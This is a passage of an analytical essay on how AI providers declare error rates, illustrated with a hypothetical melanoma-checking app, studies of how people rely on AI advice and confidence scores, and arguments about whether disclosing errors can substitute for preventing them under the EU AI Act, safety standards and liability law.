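| Version and date | Version 3.2, declared on 1 September 2026. This declaration expires when we change the model, or on 1 September 2027 if that is earlier. |
| People tested | 10,000 adults who photographed a mole at a general practice in spring 2025. Dermatologists examined all of them and followed them for a year. 100 had melanoma. |
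| Missed melanomas | The checker caught 90 melanomas and missed 10. In another 10,000 people like these, we would expect it to miss between 5 and 18. |
| False alarms | The checker flagged 495 people who did not have melanoma. The likely range is 450 to 540. |
| What a result means | Of the 585 people it flagged, 90 had melanoma. Of the 9,415 it cleared, 10 had melanoma. |
| Rejected photographs | The checker rejected photographs from another 700 people, whom these figures leave out. |
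| Where these figures do not hold | Children, phones not on our list, moles under nails, tattoos or scars, and patients whom a dermatologist has already picked out for biopsy. If a heavily blurred photograph gets through, the checker misses about 40 melanomas in 100. |

It would also give the results by skin tone, again per 10,000 people in each group, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Group | Melanomas caught | Melanomas missed | False alarms |
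|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin (9,000 tested) | 98 | 8 (3 to 16) | 483 (440 to 530) |
| Dark skin (1,000 tested) | 20 | 30 (6 to 87) | 600 (460 to 770) |

Counts with a single denominator are easier to compare than a list of percentages. "A 5% false-positive rate" could mean that 5% of healthy people get a false alarm or that 5% of alarms are false. For this checker, 85% of alarms are false. When both errors are reported per 10,000 people, readers can see that there are about 50 false alarms for each missed melanoma and judge whether that trade-off is acceptable.

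The intervals are approximate, and they describe the checker's underlying rate. The number of misses in a future group of 10,000 people could vary somewhat more, because chance affects that group as well as the test. A careful provider would therefore write "the average number per 10,000 is probably between 5 and 18", if its readers could follow the longer wording.

The row for dark skin is based on only five melanomas, three of which the checker missed. The provider should include this result despite its uncertainty, so that readers know there is no good evidence the checker works on dark skin.

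Readers can also use the description of the people tested to judge whether the figures apply to them. A clinic in a town where melanoma is half as common as among those tested should expect about half as many misses per 10,000 people, if the checker performs equally well there. But the clinic can work this out only if the declaration gives the number of people with melanoma as well as the number of errors.

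Most people will not read a page of tables before photographing a mole, so the app itself needs a shorter version. It might say: "This app misses about 1 melanoma in 10, and possibly more on dark skin. If a mole is changing, see a doctor even if the app clears it."

### A true statement that misleads

The same test would also support this advertisement:

> Tested on 10,000 people. When our app gives you the all-clear, it is right 99.9% of the time.

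Both sentences are true, since 9,405 of the 9,415 people whom the app cleared did not have melanoma. But 99% of the people tested did not have melanoma, so the all-clear only raised a typical user's chance of being free of melanoma from 99% to 99.9%. Someone with melanoma still has a 10% chance of getting the all-clear.

The figure would be nearly as high even if the app barely worked. Of the 1,000 people with dark skin, the app cleared 938, of whom 935 were healthy. The company could advertise that its all-clear is right 99.7% of the time for people with dark skin, even though the app missed three of their five melanomas.

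*Recital 74* of the Act, reproduced on a European Commission page, discourages this kind of claim by urging providers to inform deployers clearly, without "misunderstandings or misleading statements". A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself. EU medical-device law bans misleading claims about a device's performance, though the company could reply that its figure is correct and comes from a large test.

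### Favourable tests and outdated versions

Even a well-chosen metric misleads if the test was too easy. Suppose the checker clears 99% of plain, round harmless moles but only 91% of irregular ones. If users photograph equal numbers of each, its specificity in use is 95%. If 90% of the harmless moles in the test are plain, its measured specificity is 98.2%, and the declaration will imply about 180 false alarms per 10,000 people when the actual number is 495. People are more likely to photograph a mole that looks odd, so a test on randomly chosen moles could easily have this fault.

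A provider may not realise that its test made the system look more accurate than it is. Epic's definition of sepsis was defensible, but it gave the model credit for predicting cases that doctors had already noticed. Article 13 requires providers to disclose the circumstances they know of or could foresee, which is little help with a flaw that nobody has found. A description of the test lets outsiders look for such flaws. If hospitals had known from the start how Epic dated the onset of sepsis, some might have spotted the problem before the Michigan researchers did.

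A declaration also becomes wrong when the product changes. Suppose an update to the checker cuts false alarms from 495 to 250 per 10,000 people but raises missed melanomas from 10 to 20. The company can truthfully announce that accuracy has risen from 95.0% to 97.3%. A clinic that still has the old declaration will expect 10 missed melanomas per 10,000 people when there will be 20.

A declaration can also describe a newer version than the one a customer uses. Many organisations kept version 1 of Epic's sepsis model long after version 2 came out, so the better results for version 2 didn't apply to them. A declaration should name the software version it covers, and the software should display its version number so that users can check that the two match.

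An expiry date is useful even for a model that stays the same, because patients, cameras and medical definitions change. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle, and deployers must monitor the systems they use. But neither duty guarantees that the published figure will be updated when performance changes. For that, the provider has to retest the system and correct the instructions.

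### When the figure never reaches the person affected

The instructions for use that the AI Act requires are written for deployers, such as hospitals, employers and police forces. Patients, job applicants and suspects have no general right to see them.

Some will be able to find the instructions anyway, because providers of most Annex III systems must register them in an EU database and upload the instructions. Much of that database will be public. But the Act exempts providers of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control from uploading the instructions, and medical devices that are high-risk only because of Annex I don't have to be registered. A person whom police wrongly match to a crime-scene photograph, or a patient whose melanoma a hospital's software misses, may therefore never see a declared error rate.

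Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must generally tell those people that the system is in use, but need not say how often it is wrong. Recipients learn that an error is possible but have little basis for judging whether a challenge is worthwhile.

A US government pilot called WISeR shows how useful such a figure could be. In six states, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people, will approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records about the pilot through a lawsuit. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38).

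This is not quite an error rate, because the AI may have been passing doubtful cases to a person rather than rejecting them, and the reviewers could be wrong too. But a patient still waiting after the AI's decision would have had good reason to want to know that approval was more likely than not.

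## What people do with a stated error rate

Someone who knows how often a system errs can still over-rely on it, by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, by rejecting it when it is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) states that people frequently do both.

A stated error rate can help people decide whether to use a program, but it doesn't help them pick out which of its answers to overrule. Suppose a clerk judges 60% of insurance claims correctly and has a program that gets 80% right. If she can't tell which of the program's answers are wrong, she should follow all of them. If she follows the program on a random 80% of claims and trusts herself on the rest, she will be right only 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76% of the time.

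### Choosing whether to use a system

Telling people how accurate a system is can stop an inaccurate one from doing harm. In an experiment by Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, participants read five transcripts of a 1950s American game show. In each, three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying, so a random guess would be right 33% of the time. Participants guessed who was telling the truth and were paid for right answers. They then saw an AI adviser's guess for each transcript and could switch to it. The adviser was right about one, two or three of the five, and only some participants learned its accuracy.

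| Adviser's accuracy | Participants who didn't know it | Participants who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Did significantly worse than on their own | Did about as well as on their own |
| 40% | Did slightly worse, possibly by chance | Did about as well as on their own |
| 60% | Did significantly better than on their own | Did significantly better than on their own |

The researchers also asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be. People relied too much on the poor advisers because they expected AI to be better at detecting lies than these advisers were. The best adviser roughly met their expectations, so learning its accuracy changed little. Disclosing accuracy may therefore matter most for products that are less accurate than people expect AI to be.

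Participants who knew about the 20% accuracy seem to have ignored the adviser, although they could have done better by picking a contestant it had not chosen. If the adviser's choice has only a 20% chance of being right, each of the other two contestants has a 40% chance on average, whereas participants working alone were right less than 33% of the time on those transcripts.

Each adviser came with its own five transcripts, and people also found the worst adviser's transcripts harder. Comparisons between advisers therefore mix the quality of the advice with the difficulty of the task. The comparison between informed and uninformed participants is sounder because both groups read the same transcripts. But the disclosed accuracy was exactly right for each set of five transcripts, which is rarely true of a figure that a provider measured on other cases.

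*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy labels that were sometimes misleading. Participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin photograph showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 10 cents if it was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw a label of about 90% accuracy on all the good systems and a third of the bad ones, and a label of about 65% on the other bad ones.

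The value of the 90% label depended on how many of the systems were bad. These percentages follow from the design:

| Bad systems among the ten | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance that a system labelled 90% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. With six bad systems, a participant would therefore do better alone than with a system chosen at random, but better still with one labelled 90%. With nine bad systems, even the 90% label was a poor reason to delegate.

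Participants who saw the labels mostly avoided the systems marked 65%, and their results improved substantially when three or six of the ten systems were bad. This improvement was enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it was smaller when nine were bad. The labels changed which systems people chose but not how many decisions they handed over.

Without labels, participants used the AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. They found out after every decision whether it had been right, but learned only a little from this over the 30 rounds. Experience alone therefore probably cannot replace a published figure, at least when the available products keep changing, as they did in this experiment.

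### Why informed people still underuse good systems

Erlei and colleagues gave another group a second label showing the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the one good system among the ten. Participants avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to the good one. They earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating everything, which implies that they were right only about half the time on the decisions they kept.

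The researchers suggest risk aversion as one possible reason. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because a 90% chance of winning 10 cents is safer and worth more than a 50% chance of winning the same amount. Participants may instead have overrated their own judgement or doubted the labels. They may also have preferred to do the task themselves, since a wrong decision cost them little.

Another possibility is that people dislike handing over a decision without seeing the answer first. In this experiment they had to delegate or decide alone, while participants in the game-show study could compare the AI's answer with their own. But people sometimes avoid AI even when they can see its answer. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by von Schenk and others in which participants could consult a lie detector with an undisclosed accuracy of 67%. Only a minority used it,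 but those who did almost always followed it.

### Warnings and wording

A person who has decided to use a system still needs to notice its mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments on whether a short message helps people do this. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. For the first 60 images, a simulated AI suggested a diagnosis. Its suggestion was wrong for ten of them, and in all ten the same colour had a narrow majority of 60% to 40%. Participants then diagnosed another 25 images without the AI.

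In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest saw no figure. The second and third experiments replaced the figure with a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misdiagnosed the type of image that the AI got wrong. For the second experiment, the percentages are averages of two subgroups.

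| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate protects people better than stating the accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. In the second half of the AI-assisted images, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group given no figure, while the "80% correct" group did not. That doesn't show that the two wordings differ in effect, and when the researchers compared them directly, the difference was well within what chance could produce.

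Earlier studies disagree about whether the wording of an error rate matters. Vicente and Matute cite a 2005 study by Lacson and others in which the wording affected how people used an automated aid. They also cite Kim and Song, who found no difference between "a 20% error rate" and "80% accuracy". In Kim and Song's experiments, either statement made people trust the AI less and accept fewer of its recommendations than if they had seen no figure. Seeing a figure at all may therefore matter more than how it is phrased. A provider might still prefer to state the error rate rather than the accuracy, since this takes no extra effort and could help.

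After the first experiment, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 16.7%. On average, those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%, those who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27%, and those given no figure guessed 22%. The group with no figure was the most accurate but copied the most errors, so a false belief about the error rate evidently does not explain their copying. They needed to know which images the AI was getting wrong, and neither message included that information. A warning that the AI misreads samples with nearly equal numbers of dark and light cells might have worked better, but the experiments did not test one.

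The general warning had inconsistent effects. Among the 198 people in the second experiment, it cut errors on cases the AI handled badly by almost half. When the researchers repeated the test with 243 people, 165 of whom had the AI's help, warned and unwarned participants did about equally badly while the AI was on. The warning may have helped more after the AI was turned off. Unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI's help, while warned participants did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was again not significant.

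Most worryingly, warned participants with the AI made errors on 6% of the 60 images in the first part of the third experiment, compared with about 3% for people without the AI. The task was easy enough that an AI with a 17% error rate could not help much, and participants could have ignored it. Yet even warned participants misdiagnosed about a third of the images the AI got wrong, although they could see the evidence themselves.

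The experiment shows that warned users can still make mistakes they would easily have avoided without AI. But if the AI is better than its users, its good advice may outweigh the errors they copy. The warning did not seem to make participants reject good advice. Their error rates on the other images were low with or without it, though most of those images were very easy.

### Confidence in single answers

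An overall error rate doesn't show which outputs are wrong. A confidence score for each case can help, but only if the scores distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones well and people respond sensibly to them.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

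Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles the researchers call "calibrated", where the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong. It rose by only 2 points on the seven miscalibrated puzzles, where the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right. On the remaining five, the AI had medium confidence.

Participants largely believed the labels. When the AI was right, most people who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one if the AI was highly confident, but kept their wrong answer if it was unsure. People who had started with a right answer were more likely to abandon it for a wrong one if the AI was confident. Participants rated confident advice as clearly more useful than hesitant advice, and how well the confidence matched correctness made only a small difference to their ratings.

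This experiment tests discrimination at least as much as calibration in the usual sense. On the calibrated puzzles, confidence separated right from wrong answers perfectly, and on the miscalibrated ones the relationship was exactly reversed. Real systems usually fall in between, so a typical confidence score probably has a smaller effect in either direction. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves, because all participants saw the same puzzles in the same order.

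Other work seems to contradict this result. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes research in which people made better decisions when the AI's confidence was not calibrated. People tended to ignore advice that sounded uncertain, even when it was better founded than their own judgment. They took good advice more often when the AI was made to sound more confident.

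The two findings can both be right if exaggeration preserves the order of the scores. Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time on one group of cases and 80% on another, but displays confidence scores of 75% and 95%. The exaggeration makes its calibration poor but leaves its discrimination unchanged, and a user who ignores anything below 90% will now follow it on the second group. Fregosi and colleagues' misleading labels, by contrast, reversed the order. Exaggeration is still a risky remedy, because a user who must decide whether an 80% chance is good enough for a dangerous operation needs the true number, and people may discount the scores once they discover the inflation.

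It is also unclear how people understand a percentage. Fregosi and colleagues used words instead of numbers because earlier researchers had disagreed about whether 75% counted as high or medium confidence. Words avoid false precision, but a provider must then decide what "high" means, and users may interpret it differently.

### Dividing the work instead of sharing the score

An organisation can also use case-level confidence to decide who handles each case, instead of relying on people to interpret it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) compared the two approaches in a fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. The AI, GPT-4o, had no web access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities to match the actual share of true statements.

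In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's probability that each one was true. When that probability was 50%, people classified the statement correctly 62% of the time, so their own judgment added information. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI.

The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work and tested them on 2,000 new participants, who each judged 40 statements.

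| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| People who see one of only three possible probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people without its probability otherwise | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people with its probability otherwise | 74.9% |

People did clearly better when they saw the AI's probabilities, but still slightly worse than the AI alone. The best results came from letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest. On those remaining cases, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The confidence scores were therefore most useful for deciding which cases to give to people. Three levels of confidence were also as useful to people as the full range, so showing a more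 precise score may not help much.

People made poor use of the confident predictions mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as certainly true, 16% were false, and of those they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%, but the researchers estimate that this drop in effort did little to reduce accuracy.

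The advantage of dividing the work between people and AI may not last. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. This estimate assumes people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. It also concerns members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might catch errors the public would miss.

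### What happens with professionals

Most of these participants were students or paid volunteers doing short tasks with little at stake. Doctors know more about the task, have more to lose from a mistake and may use the same system for years. Their expertise should help them spot some errors, but routine and time pressure might make them miss others. So percentages such as the 58% of decisions delegated in the study by Erlei and colleagues are poor predictions of what would happen in a hospital or a government office.

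Professionals, too, have difficulty combining AI predictions with their own judgement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities for possible diseases and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each diagnosis with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

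The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet on average its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. Its predictions improved the diagnoses when they were highly confident but worsened them when they were uncertain, and the two effects offset each other. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses.

The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease has a 50% probability before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a radiologist sees a shadow that raises it to 70%. The AI also reports 70%. If the two opinions were independent, the odds would multiply to (7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, or a probability of about 84%. But if the AI based its estimate only on the same shadow, the probability is still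 70%. Even a perfectly calibrated score can therefore mislead a careful professional who doesn't know what information it reflects.

As in the fact-checking study, the researchers concluded that most cases should go either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist with AI help. They also found that many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help if radiologists learned to weigh the AI's predictions correctly. Some professionals may already do so. Erlei and colleagues cite a study by Reverberi and others in which endoscopists rationally combined AI advice with their own judgement.

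The radiology experiment resembled real work more closely than the online studies, since many radiologists work remotely with similar software. But no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and the radiologists received a probability for each case. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how doctors respond to a stated error rate for a whole system.

Evidence from actual practice is less clear. In the melanoma study by Marchetti and colleagues, dermatologists saw an algorithm's score for real patients, but every lesion was biopsied whatever they decided. The 2026 police inspection observed decisions that did have consequences, and found that some officers relied too heavily on face matches. It did not compare officers who knew the software's error rate with officers who didn't, so it cannot show whether knowing the rate would have helped.

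Long use of an AI system may also change professionals' own judgement. Vicente and Matute describe a 2024 case study by Kwong and others, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. If so, a hospital that wants to know how its doctors perform without AI should measure this before introducing the system, because their earlier judgement may not return when it is switched off.

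## When disclosure can take the place of prevention

The 2019 clause about indicating likely errors applies only to errors that are unavoidable. A provider might draw a bolder conclusion, that telling people about errors can do the job of preventing them. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers cannot avoid some errors at an acceptable cost.
2. People who know how often these errors occur can guard against them.
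3. Telling people the error rate therefore achieves what prevention would have achieved.

Step 1 is true of nearly every AI system. Even expert dermatologists miss some melanomas, so nobody should expect a skin-cancer checker to catch them all. The other two steps are more doubtful.

### The best case for disclosure

Medicine already relies partly on disclosure. If an operation has a 1% risk of nerve damage that no surgeon can remove, the surgeon tells the patient, who may accept it because the untreated condition is worse. Patients also differ in what they value. A pianist might refuse a hand operation that most people would accept, so a rule that banned or required the operation would be wrong for some patients. People could similarly decide whether to use a skin checker that misses one melanoma in ten.

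A patient who consents to surgery accepts only the risk that remains when the surgeon works competently. Accepting a 1% risk of infection doesn't give the surgeon permission to skip handwashing. Informed consent therefore supports disclosure in place of prevention only for residual risk, which is the risk left after design changes and safeguards. It doesn't justify merely disclosing a risk that the provider could easily have reduced.

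Withholding an imperfect tool can also lead to deaths. The checker misses ten melanomas per 10,000 people, compared with 35 for the generalist doctors its users would otherwise see. If the developers spend another year getting the misses down to five before releasing it, the doctors will miss 25 more melanomas per 10,000 people in that year than the current checker would have. Waiting also has no benefit, since the provider could release the checker now and update it later.

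This is a strong argument for releasing the checker, but it depends little on disclosure. The 25 people benefit because the checker is better than their doctors, and they would benefit just as much without seeing its error rate.

Finally, published ratings can push suppliers to improve. In theory, this might happen even if no one requires them to publish. If buyers can verify quality and publishing costs nothing, the best supplier will publish its error rate. Buyers will then assume that silent suppliers are worse, so the next best has a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Erlei and colleagues note that in practice this process often stops early, because sellers publish selectively or hide bad news in complex disclosures.

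Compulsory and independent ratings have a better record. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards in healthcare also changed providers' behaviour, but led to risk selection, in which providers favour patients who are less likely to lower their scores. An AI provider could similarly have its checker decline difficult photographs.

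Restaurant hygiene grades are a good reason to publish AI error rates. But the grades protect diners partly by getting kitchens to become cleaner, so disclosure works partly by causing prevention. Disclosure also relies on customers being able to go elsewhere, and a person whose photograph is in a police database can't choose which face-recognition software the police use.

### How many errors checking removes

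Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Its provider publishes this rate, and users respond by checking half of the outputs. That half contains about 100 errors, and users catch 60% of them, so about 140 of the 200 errors remain. If the provider had halved the error rate instead, 100 errors would remain even if users checked nothing.

If users check a random share c of the outputs and catch a share d of the errors in those outputs, the share of errors remaining is 1 − c × d. For checking to remove as many errors as halving the error rate would, c × d must be at least 50%. Users who catch 60% of the errors in the outputs they check would therefore have to check about 83% of all outputs.

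| What happens | Errors remaining |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 200 |
| Users check a random half and catch 60% of the errors in it | 140 |
| The provider halves the error rate and nobody checks | 100 |
| The provider halves the error rate and users check as before | 70 |
| Users check the half with the lowest confidence, which contains 90% of the errors | 92 |

The last row shows that checking can work better than halving the error rate, but only if users have both the published 2% error rate and a confidence estimate for each case that separates correct outputs from errors well.

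Disclosure may not account for all 60 errors that users catch in the second row. If users would have checked 40% of the outputs without seeing the error rate, they would have caught 48 errors anyway, and disclosure would account for only 12.

Checking 5,000 outputs at two minutes each also takes 167 hours, or nearly three hours for each error caught. Prevention is a one-time expense for the provider, but users have to check every output, so a comparison based only on the provider's costs will favour disclosure too much.

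Prevention could leave more errors than disclosure if it leads users to stop checking. Suppose a system makes 200 errors, and users who check everything catch 60% of them, leaving 80. If the provider halves the error rate and users stop checking because the system now seems good enough, 100 errors remain. A provider that improves a system should therefore find out whether its users still check as carefully as before.

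### The conditions for substitution

The arithmetic assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that somebody is able and willing to check for them. Disclosure can replace prevention only if several conditions are met.

Disclosure can take the place of prevention only if the error rate is known and applies to the case at hand. Someone who believes a risk is 10% when it is 60% will take too little care. The provider may not know the rate of rare errors, because testing cannot establish it.

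**The person told the error rate is the one at risk, or acts for them.** Suppose a company uses an AI tool to reject job applications, and 2% of the rejections are mistakes. A wrong rejection costs the company £50 and the applicant £5,000. A human check costs £5 and always finds the mistake. Checking a rejection is worth £100 to the applicant but only £1 to the company, so the company has no financial reason to pay for the check, even though it knows the exact error rate. A doctor choosing a test for a patient does have a reason to act on the test's error rate, because the doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest.

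Disclosing an error rate can take the place of preventing errors only if the people affected can check the system's output or refuse its use in time. Refusing also requires an alternative. If the only hospital in a district uses a certain sepsis model, a patient who dislikes its error rate has little choice.

**The harm is limited or reversible.** Checking almost always misses some errors. Missing 140 clumsy sentences may not matter much, but missing 140 wrong drug doses could kill people.

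**The errors do not affect many users at once.** Suppose 1,000 clinics each see one patient with an unusual kind of melanoma, and each doctor independently has a 10% chance of missing it. About 100 patients will go undiagnosed, almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose every clinic relies on the same AI model, which has a 10% chance of being unable to recognise this kind of melanoma at all. The average is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 patients go undiagnosed. A second opinion from another clinic won't help, because that clinic uses the same model.

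In the second situation, each patient could sensibly accept a 10% risk, but no patient can decide whether the country should accept a 10% chance of missing every case. A regulator or a health service has to make that decision, and it could require the clinics to use more than one model. One advantage of shared errors is that once somebody has found the fault, a single repair corrects them everywhere.

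### Three cases

A drafting assistant for letters and reports comes close to meeting all the conditions. The user is normally the one embarrassed by a mistake, and can read the draft before sending it and correct it easily. If the provider says that about 2% of the factual statements are wrong, a careful user can check the ones that matter.

Even so, people often send drafts without checking them. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations that AI had invented, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after citing 15 cases that did not exist. By then most lawyers had presumably heard that chatbots invent citations, and checking whether a case exists takes minutes. The tracker doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many court filings AI helped to write, and some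 of the increase may come from more people looking for invented citations.

The assistant's errors also harm some people who never used it. A client may lose a case because their lawyer cited an invented precedent. Deloitte Australia partly refunded the government for a review that cost about 440,000 Australian dollars and contained fabricated academic references.

Invented citations are also easy to prevent, because software can look up every cited case in a legal database before the user sees the draft. If 200 of 10,000 citations are invented and the lookup catches 95% of them, ten remain, compared with 140 when users check half by hand. The lookup would miss a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point, so the user still has to read each case. A provider can therefore reasonably leave wording and judgement to an informed user, but it should prevent the errors that a simple program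 can find.

The skin-cancer checker is a harder case. The risk falls mostly on its users, who can choose not to use it. But they cannot check its answer by looking at the mole, and a late diagnosis may be fatal. The declared error rate is also a poor guide for people with dark skin.

Users could do little with the knowledge that the checker misses 10% of melanomas. Of the 9,415 people it clears, ten have melanoma. To find all ten, everyone it clears would have to see a doctor, so the checker would save almost nobody a visit. That would take more than 900 appointments for each melanoma found, even if the doctors never missed one.

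More specific advice would work much better. Suppose 5% of the people the app clears have a changing mole, including six of the ten whose melanoma it missed. If the app tells everyone with a changing mole to see a doctor whatever its result, about 470 appointments will find six melanomas, or one in every 78. This advice tells people when to doubt the app's result without giving an error rate.

Disclosure does less for users with dark skin. It can stop them from relying on a false all-clear, but it doesn't give them a checker that works. For that, the developers need to collect more photographs of dark skin and retrain the checker. Until then, the app could refer these users to a doctor instead of clearing them.

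A driverless car facing a pedestrian meets almost none of the conditions for disclosure to take the place of prevention. The passenger may have read the company's safety figures, but the pedestrian probably hasn't and never agreed to the risk. At 25 miles per hour, the car covers about 22 metres in two seconds, and knowing that such cars fail to detect one pedestrian in a million would not help anyone get out of the way. The only real way to refuse the risk is to stay off the street. A fault in one software release would also affect every car running it.

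| Condition | Drafting assistant | Skin-cancer checker | Driverless car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate known and applicable | Roughly, if tested on similar drafts | Yes for light skin, no for dark skin | Better for injuries than for deaths |
| Person told bears the risk | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Can check or refuse in time | Yes | Can refuse, but needs a doctor to check | No |
| Harm limited or reversible | Usually, until the draft is sent | Often not | No |
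| Errors do not strike many at once | Not always, but each user can correct the draft | No | No |

Publishing a self-driving car's crash rate is still worthwhile, because a regulator can withdraw the company's permit if the rate is too high. That protects pedestrians through prevention, by keeping unsafe cars off the road. Waymo's record of fewer injuries than human drivers is a good argument for allowing its cars, whether or not pedestrians know about it.

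### Why engineers put warnings last

Safety engineers deal with hazards in a settled order. ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, tells designers to remove the hazard through the design if they can, then add guards and other protective measures, and only then rely on information for users. Information must not replace the first two steps. For a dangerous gap between two rollers, a designer should first try to make the gap too small for a finger, then fit a guard, and finally put up a sign about any remaining risk.

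This order is used because a smaller gap protects everybody who uses the machine, whereas a sign protects only those who read it, understand it, remember it and act on it while busy with something else. If 80% of users manage each of those four steps, independently of the others, the sign protects about 41% of users.

ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, also ranks information given to users below safe design and protective measures. The current edition counts such information as reducing risk, but an annex to the 2012 European edition did not allow manufacturers to count it at all.

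Article 9(5) of the AI Act puts prevention before disclosure for high-risk AI systems. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must add measures to control the risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires, including the declared accuracy, and train them where appropriate. The remaining risk must be acceptable. A provider therefore can't comply just by declaring a high error rate if it could feasibly have built a better system.

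For the skin-cancer checker, better training data would count as design, and software that rejects blurred photographs would count as a control measure. A confidence score for each photograph could fall into either of the lower levels. The score is only information if the app shows "60% confident" and leaves the user to decide what to do, but it becomes part of a control measure if the app automatically sends every photograph that scores below 90% to a dermatologist.

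Like the Act's disclosure duties, Article 9(5) doesn't apply yet and mostly leaves providers to judge their own compliance. But it does put prevention before disclosure. It is also consistent with the first step of the argument for disclosure, since it doesn't require providers to remove every risk.

In the July 2026 regulation that postponed these duties, the European Parliament and Council also took a strict prevention-first approach to AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. They banned systems designed for this purpose. They also banned any system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the provider has adequate safeguards that reliably prevent them. The examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. They do not include warning users, which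 makes sense because the person in the picture is usually not the user.

The usual objection to such a strict order is that it could waste money. If a redesign costs a million pounds and prevents one minor injury that a clear label would probably have prevented too, the label seems the better choice. This objection is fair for minor harms to the people who read the label, but much weaker for serious harms to other people.

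### Warnings and product liability

Warnings once gave sellers more protection under American law. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1965 summary of case law, said that sellers could assume people would read and follow a warning, and that a product was not defective if it was safe when they did. The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, rejected this view. It says that a product can be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, and that a warning does not excuse the manufacturer from adopting that design. Neither text is binding, and states differ in how far they follow them.

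In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a warning did not make up for the lack of a safer design. A 16-inch tyre exploded and injured a mechanic who was fitting it to a 16.5-inch wheel, although a label on the tyre warned against doing so. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the jury's finding that the tyre was defective, because the mechanic's mistake was foreseeable and competitors were using a safer design that would have protected him from it.

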